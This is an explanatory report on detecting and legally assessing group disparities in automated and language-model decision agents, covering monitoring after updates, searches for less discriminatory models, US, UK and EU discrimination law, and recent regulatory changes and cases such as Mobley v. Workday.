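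Even a well-enforced annual audit can miss a serious problem. Suppose a fraud agent flags groups A and B at the same rate for ten months, and then an update makes it flag B twice as often as A. Over the year, the ratio of B's flag rate to A's averages (10 × 1 + 2 × 2)/12, or 1.17, which is within the usual limit. The operator's monthly figures would show the change clearly if the agent handled enough cases each month.

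An outside auditor is still a valuable check on the operator. DWP chose its own measures, comparison groups and definition of a good outcome, and a critical outsider would probably have questioned the verdict on couples. Auditors could also test the monitoring by adding a known disparity to a copy of the log and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

### When a language-model agent changes

A language-model agent can change whenever the provider updates the model, a developer rewrites the prompt or an engineer connects a new database, whereas a scoring model stays the same until someone retrains it. The operator should monitor each changed version as a new agent and never average its results with those of the old version.

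Restarting a sequential test at every update increases the overall risk of a false alarm. With 12 updates a year and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Raising the alarm threshold from 20 to 240 lowers that chance to at most 5%. Detecting a doubling then takes about 100 flags instead of 55, so frequent updates make a bias harder to catch before the next update.

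The operator can learn more quickly by running the new version in the background on the same live cases as the old one, without letting it act. Suppose the two versions disagree about 60 members of group B. The new version flags 45 people whom the old one cleared, and clears 15 whom the old one flagged. If the update had made the agent neither harsher nor more lenient, the disagreements would split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 45 to 15, in either direction, would occur by chance roughly once in 7,400 comparisons. If the disagreements in group A split 20 to 20, the update has probably made the agent harsher on B alone. Random variation between runs adds disagreements in both directions, which makes a real change harder to see but seldom creates a split this lopsided.

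A background run can't test everything, because the agent never receives claimants' replies to its questions. Before switching over fully, the operator can give the new version a random 10% of live cases and compare the groups' outcomes at each step. An update may leave refusals unchanged but make the agent ask one group for more documents, and some of those people will give up before anyone records a decision. To capture this harm, the operator can count abandoned cases by group, alongside flags and refusals.

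## Justifying or correcting a disparity under the law

A monitoring alarm shows that an agent's outcomes differ between groups, but not whether the difference is unlawful. The legal answer usually depends on which practice causes it, whether the organisation has a good enough reason for that practice, and whether an alternative would work as well with a smaller disparity.

### Finding the practice responsible

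An operator can look for the cause of a disparity by replaying logged cases and changing one part of the system at a time. For example, the fraud agent's added rule on address history made recent migrants 3.7 times as likely as settled residents to face a check. Replaying the cases without the rule brings the ratio back to 1, so the disparity comes from the rule rather than the model. If the cause lies inside the model, the operator can retrain it several times, leaving out a different input each time, to see which removal narrows the gap.

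Under American law, a claimant normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes an exception if the claimant shows that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, in which case the whole process counts as one practice. That exception may well cover a language model that reads a CV and returns a decision, but probably not a points system with 15 inputs.

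### The American test

The test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that a lack of intent did not save the requirements. The ruling interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, and Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991. As the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets it out, a case has three steps:

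1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

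Suppose a hiring agent rejects everyone with a two-year employment gap, and a mother sues, showing that the filter rejects far more women than men. The employer must then show that a gap helps predict how well people do this job. It needs evidence about work, such as the performance of people it hired with and without gaps. Showing that the agent accurately reproduces past hiring decisions isn't enough, because past recruiters may have disliked gaps for no good reason. Even if the employer has evidence about work, the mother could propose a filter that ignores gaps spent raising children.

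The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978, describe three kinds of evidence for the second step. An employer can show that scores predict job performance, that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for typists, or that it measures a trait the job requires. An employer using a learned model usually has to rely on the first kind, so it needs performance records that are free of bias.

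Age discrimination falls under a separate statute with an easier defence. An employer can win by showing that its practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory practice exists.

### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

Section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. To justify the practice, the organisation must show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. British courts ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the practice serves it, whether a less harmful practice would achieve it, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. EU equality directives similarly require the means to be appropriate and necessary.

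The British test differs from the American one in two ways that matter to an operator. The organisation must address alternatives in its own defence, whereas an American claimant must prove that one exists. A practice can also fail because it does too much harm for what it achieves, even if nothing else works as well. Saving money alone cannot justify a disparity.

British claimants don't have to explain the cause of a disparity. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass before promotion. Candidates from ethnic minorities passed at 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The court held that the claimants did not need to find the reason, but had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage by failing. This helps claimants challenge opaque models, because an organisation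 can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't know how its model reaches decisions.

Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before and while they use a system. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier treated its training data as a trade secret, but that did not excuse the force. A council that bought a fraud model on the same terms would have the same problem.

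A court could also test DWP's claim that its advances model is "reasonable and proportionate". The short delay for claimants weighs in the model's favour, but if the court considered less harmful alternatives, it would want to know how much fraud a version with a smaller age gap would miss.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

With most datasets, developers can train many models that are about equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. The models may differ only in the random numbers used to start training, or in which of two overlapping inputs they rely on. Some produce smaller disparities than others, so a developer who trains only one model leaves the size of the disparity largely to chance.

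A search goes as follows:

1. Define the business purpose, the measure of performance and the largest acceptable loss before training anything.
2. Train many candidates with different starting points, inputs, settings and fairness penalties. For a language-model agent, vary the prompt, the underlying model and the form of the question.
3. Discard candidates that perform too badly, and rank the rest by disparity.
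4. Test the best few on fresh cases, and check groups that the search did not target.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants in each of two groups and enough money for 10,000 loans. Its search produces two serious candidates.

| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio of approval rates | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0.67 | 500 |
| Candidate X | 5,600 | 4,400 | 0.79 | 500 |
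| Candidate Y | 5,300 | 4,700 | 0.89 | 530 |

Candidate X loses no money and narrows the gap, so under a test like that in *Griggs* the lender would struggle to justify keeping its current model. X still falls just short of the four-fifths rule, but the legal test requires a better practice, not a particular ratio. Candidate Y is harder to assess because it causes 30 extra defaults. If each default costs $5,000, they cost $150,000 in total, or $15 a loan. An American court that insisted on equal effectiveness could reject Y because of this cost, while a British court might weigh the $15 a loan against the 300 extra loans to group B.

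The room for improvement has a mathematical limit. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of two equally large groups who would repay, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the shares a model approves, and $e$ its overall error rate. A group's approval rate can differ from its repayment rate only through errors, so the difference is at most that group's error rate. Adding the two groups together gives

$$|s_A-s_B|\ \ge\ |p_A-p_B|-2e$$

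If 90% of group A and 80% of group B would repay, a model that is wrong about 2% of people must leave a gap of at least six percentage points. For a model that is wrong about 15%, the formula sets no minimum. Real models of credit or job performance make many mistakes, so the limit seldom rules out an improvement, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone can find one. Searching every possible model isn't feasible, so a failed search proves little about untried models.

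Chance can also make a search look successful. With 5,000 test applicants per group and approval rates near 50%, the measured gap has a standard error of about one percentage point. If 100 models had the same true gap and independent errors, the best of them would appear about 2.5 points better than average. Testing all the models on the same applicants reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so the best models need to be tested again on new applicants.

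### The Upstart monitorship

The best-known dispute over such a search involved Upstart, an American lending platform whose model uses education and employment as well as credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that the model could penalise people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports, the last in March 2024.

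The monitor found disparities in approval rates for Black applicants and looked for alternatives to Upstart's model. It identified one that narrowed the gap, but the monitor and Upstart disagreed about whether it performed well enough. The monitor argued that an alternative should count as comparable if its accuracy fell within the range of statistical uncertainty around the existing model's. Upstart did not accept that standard, and the monitorship ended without agreement.

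If candidate Y and the current model had each been used to make a separate 10,000 loans, the 95% interval for the difference in defaults would run from about 31 fewer with Y to 91 more. Under the monitor's approach, Y would therefore count as comparable to the current model. The lender's best estimate is still that Y will lead to 30 extra defaults per 10,000 loans, and if it accepted a loss like that at each retraining, the losses could add up. But a lender that rejects every alternative with a slightly worse average is treating noise as a business need. It could settle most cases by collecting more data, or by agreeing in advance how many dollars per loan a smaller disparity is worth, a figure Upstart and its monitor did not have.

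### American federal law in December 2026

The federal government has spent 20 months withdrawing its support for disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders, then changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. According to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the new version states that the Act does not provide for that test.

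The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Lenders still may not use neutral criteria as proxies if they designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* points out. That wording fits a manager who picks postcodes to exclude Black borrowers, but hardly fits a model that learned the same pattern from repayment data without anyone noticing.

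The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are suing to overturn the rule. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, sell testing of models for disparities, so they have a commercial interest in the case. Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart, is among the plaintiffs' lawyers. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which it thinks may well side with the CFPB because the Act lacks the language that usually supports disparate-impact claims. NCLC disagrees, arguing that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs*.

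In employment, the main change came on 9 June 2026 with an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch. It concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had been reading the statute unconstitutionally. The opinion does not abolish the three-step test, but it changes how each step works:

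| Step | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|
| Causation | The claimant must show that the specific practice, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity |
| Business necessity | The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and common selection methods are presumed job-related |
| Alternative | The claimant must prove that the alternative is equally effective, including in cost, and a reasonable doubt about this favours the employer |

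The opinion's examples of methods presumed to be job-related include background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores. If the presumption also covers an AI screening score, an employer would almost never need to show that the score predicts performance. On the last step, the opinion's reasoning would have supported Upstart's position over its monitor's.

The EEOC has since withdrawn much of its guidance. At the end of June it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, so employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on them in good faith (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

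By two votes to one, the commission decided on 8 December 2026 to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines' standards for selection methods, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The National Law Review reports that the government's published agenda had projected an effective date in January 2027, and that the EEOC's action would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines. Employers can still use the four-fifths rule as a rough screen because it was never a legal definition of discrimination.

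On the same day, the EEOC ended a 1966 requirement that large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex every year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) quotes the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, as saying that some companies misused the data to favour particular groups. Investigators can still subpoena such data but will find it harder to decide which companies to investigate.

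### What remains enforceable

These changes did not repeal any statute, and an Office of Legal Counsel opinion does not bind the courts. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) advises employers to keep following the established test, because workers can still sue under Title VII and state agencies can enforce their own laws. Employers' legal risk now comes mainly from private lawsuits and the states rather than from federal investigators.

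| Decision | Federal agencies' position | Remaining route for a claim about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, by race or sex | Narrow reading of Title VII | Private suits under Title VII, and state law |
| Hiring, by age | The June opinion leaves it aside | Private suits under the age discrimination statute, and state law |
| Mortgages and other housing credit | A January 2026 proposal to repeal the housing department's regulation | The Fair Housing Act, and state law |
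| Credit cards, car loans and personal loans | No liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | State law, or a court that rejects the CFPB's reading |

Housing credit has the firmest protection of these, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. A lender that offers both mortgages and personal loans may therefore face different federal tests for two models built from the same data.

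### Does liability for outcomes make firms decide by race?

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to choose people partly by race. It reasons that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer who can be sued over outcomes alone is always exposed, and the easiest protection is to equalize outcomes across groups. Proving that a test is valid is a poor substitute, because the Uniform Guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the kind of study. The Office would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

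Former EEOC officials published a rebuttal on 1 July. As Husch Blackwell summarises it, they say the opinion offers no evidence that employers respond in this way. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, language about effects. They also object that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

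The officials add that disparate-impact law is one of the few rules that make employers check automated systems. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC and signed the rebuttal, makes the same case in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* and argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

The worry about quotas is partly justified when liability depends on a ratio and the defence is expensive. An unbiased agent can fail the four-fifths rule by chance, and a nervous employer could adjust a few decisions to pass. But a test of intent works badly for learned models. A model can penalise language ability or a career gap because doing so fit past data, without anybody wanting that result. A court would then find no motive, even though the applicant is worse off.

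The opinion offers a partial answer by accepting that refusing an equally good alternative can be evidence of intent. But an employer that doesn't compare models has no alternative to refuse, and an applicant lacks the model and data needed to find one. The narrow reading therefore gives employers a reason not to look for alternatives. Liability for outcomes seems more justified for learned models than for traditional tests, because there is less intent to find and developers can compare alternatives easily. The case for it is much weaker if the law accepts only a perfectly even result as a defence.

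Under both the opinion and *Griggs*, the doctrine protects everyone. Several studies have found that language models favour Black and female candidates, and a white or male applicant rejected by such a model could use the same three steps.

### When the correction is discrimination

Fixing a disparity can itself be disparate treatment. The leading American case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit over the disparity. The firefighters who would have been promoted sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that an employer may not take such a step because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

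The court also said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. This distinction between designing a test and changing its results applies fairly well to machine learning. Changing results takes something from identifiable people, whereas changing a model during development affects people who have not yet been scored. The table applies the distinction to corrections in American hiring.

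| Correction | When the employer uses group data | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping an input unrelated to the job | In testing | Lowest risk |
| Choosing the less disparate of two equally good models | In development | Supported by the third step of the test, but open to attack if the aim was racial balance |
| Reweighting or a fairness penalty | In training | Unsettled. The live model treats identical inputs identically, but race shaped its weights |
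| Separate thresholds by race or sex | At each decision | Forbidden for employment tests by the 1991 Act |
| Discarding results after seeing them | After the decisions | Unlawful without the strong evidence that *Ricci* requires |

The 1991 Act explicitly forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate thresholds performed best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison of debiasing techniques, but American employers cannot legally use them for those groups. Developers in the US therefore have to accept a somewhat worse trade-off from methods that use group data only in training.

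Even those methods are less safe than they were. The Office of Legal Counsel says that a neutral practice counts as intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it in order to alter the racial balance. This appears to conflict with the Office's own third step. If an employer refuses an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap, it may invite an inference of discrimination, but adopting the model because of the smaller gap may lead to a discrimination claim. The most defensible course is to document a reason that doesn't depend on the ratio, such as removing an input that doesn't predict performance or correcting labels known to be wrong. For example, if past enforcement has inflated group B's fraud rate, reweighting makes the model more accurate, which is a reason unrelated to balance.

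Legal support for programmes that openly favour a group has also weakened. Two Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary affirmative action in employment still stand, but the EEOC's guidance on them is no longer in effect. Under the new Regulation B, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special credit programme.

In Britain, setting separate thresholds by race or sex would normally be direct discrimination, which an organisation can't justify. The Equality Act allows an organisation to justify direct discrimination only when it is based on age. The Act also permits some positive action, such as preferring a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified one in recruitment, but an employer may not apply that preference as a blanket policy. Using group data to test a model and choose between versions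 does not in itself treat any applicant differently.

### State laws

Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They prohibit the use of systems that discriminate, require employers to keep relevant records for four years, and make the quality or absence of anti-bias testing relevant to a claim or defence. This gives employers a reason to test, which the federal opinion tends to remove. From January 2027, separate privacy rules require businesses to tell people about automated technology used for significant decisions and, in many cases, to let them opt out.

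New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. They apply to automated tools and cover areas including employment, housing and lending. An organisation has to show that its practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest, which is a much stricter test than reasonableness. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups.

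In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination, which would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent it. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and have since been moving towards a narrower law based on notices, explanations and human review. Operators there should check which text applies before designing a compliance programme. The president criticised the law by name in an executive order of December 2025, which also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

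### The EU AI Act

The EU already bans indirect discrimination, and its AI Act adds preparatory duties for high-risk uses of AI. These uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The duties that apply to a bank's lending agent may therefore not apply to its fraud agent, even though a customer can lose an account because of a mistaken fraud flag.

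The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for likely biases and take steps to prevent and correct them. Providers must also manage risks, log events and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent staff to that oversight, monitor operation and keep logs. Public bodies and lenders must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act sets no maximum disparity, so whether a particular gap is lawful still depends on equality law.

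These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The equality directives apply in the meantime.

The Act also loosens the privacy limits on monitoring. Article 10 lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, avoid sharing it with other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The omnibus proposal extended this permission to other AI systems.

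### Mobley v. Workday

Most employers buy their screening software, so a rejected applicant has to decide whether to sue the employer, the vendor or both. *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a federal court in California in 2023, is the main test of whether the vendor can be liable. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying.

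Workday argued that employers make the decisions and that it only supplies software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. She reasoned that Workday can be an employer's agent if the employer delegates to it the task of rejecting or advancing candidates, and that Title VII and the age and disability statutes cover employers' agents. Otherwise companies could escape liability by delegating their screening to a supplier. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, so the case depends on disparate-impact liability, which the federal government now wants to narrow.

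In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over who had been denied recommendations since September 2020. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. These rulings decided who can be sued and who may join the case, but not whether the software discriminates.

It will be difficult for the claimants to prove that Workday's software disadvantages older applicants. Workday's customers use different settings for different jobs, so a low success rate for older applicants could come from the software, an employer's own requirements or the mix of people who applied. The claimants need recommendation rates by age for comparable candidates, and only Workday and its customers hold those records. Bone and colleagues found an age penalty in language models, which makes the allegation plausible,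 but they did not test Workday's software. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, which takes a strict view of causation, doesn't formally apply because it leaves age claims aside, but the claimants still have to isolate the software's effect.

An employer can be liable for a disparity even if its vendor is too. Before signing a contract, the employer should therefore secure the right to see results by group, test the system on its own applicants, receive notice of updates and switch off any feature that causes a disparity the employer can't justify.
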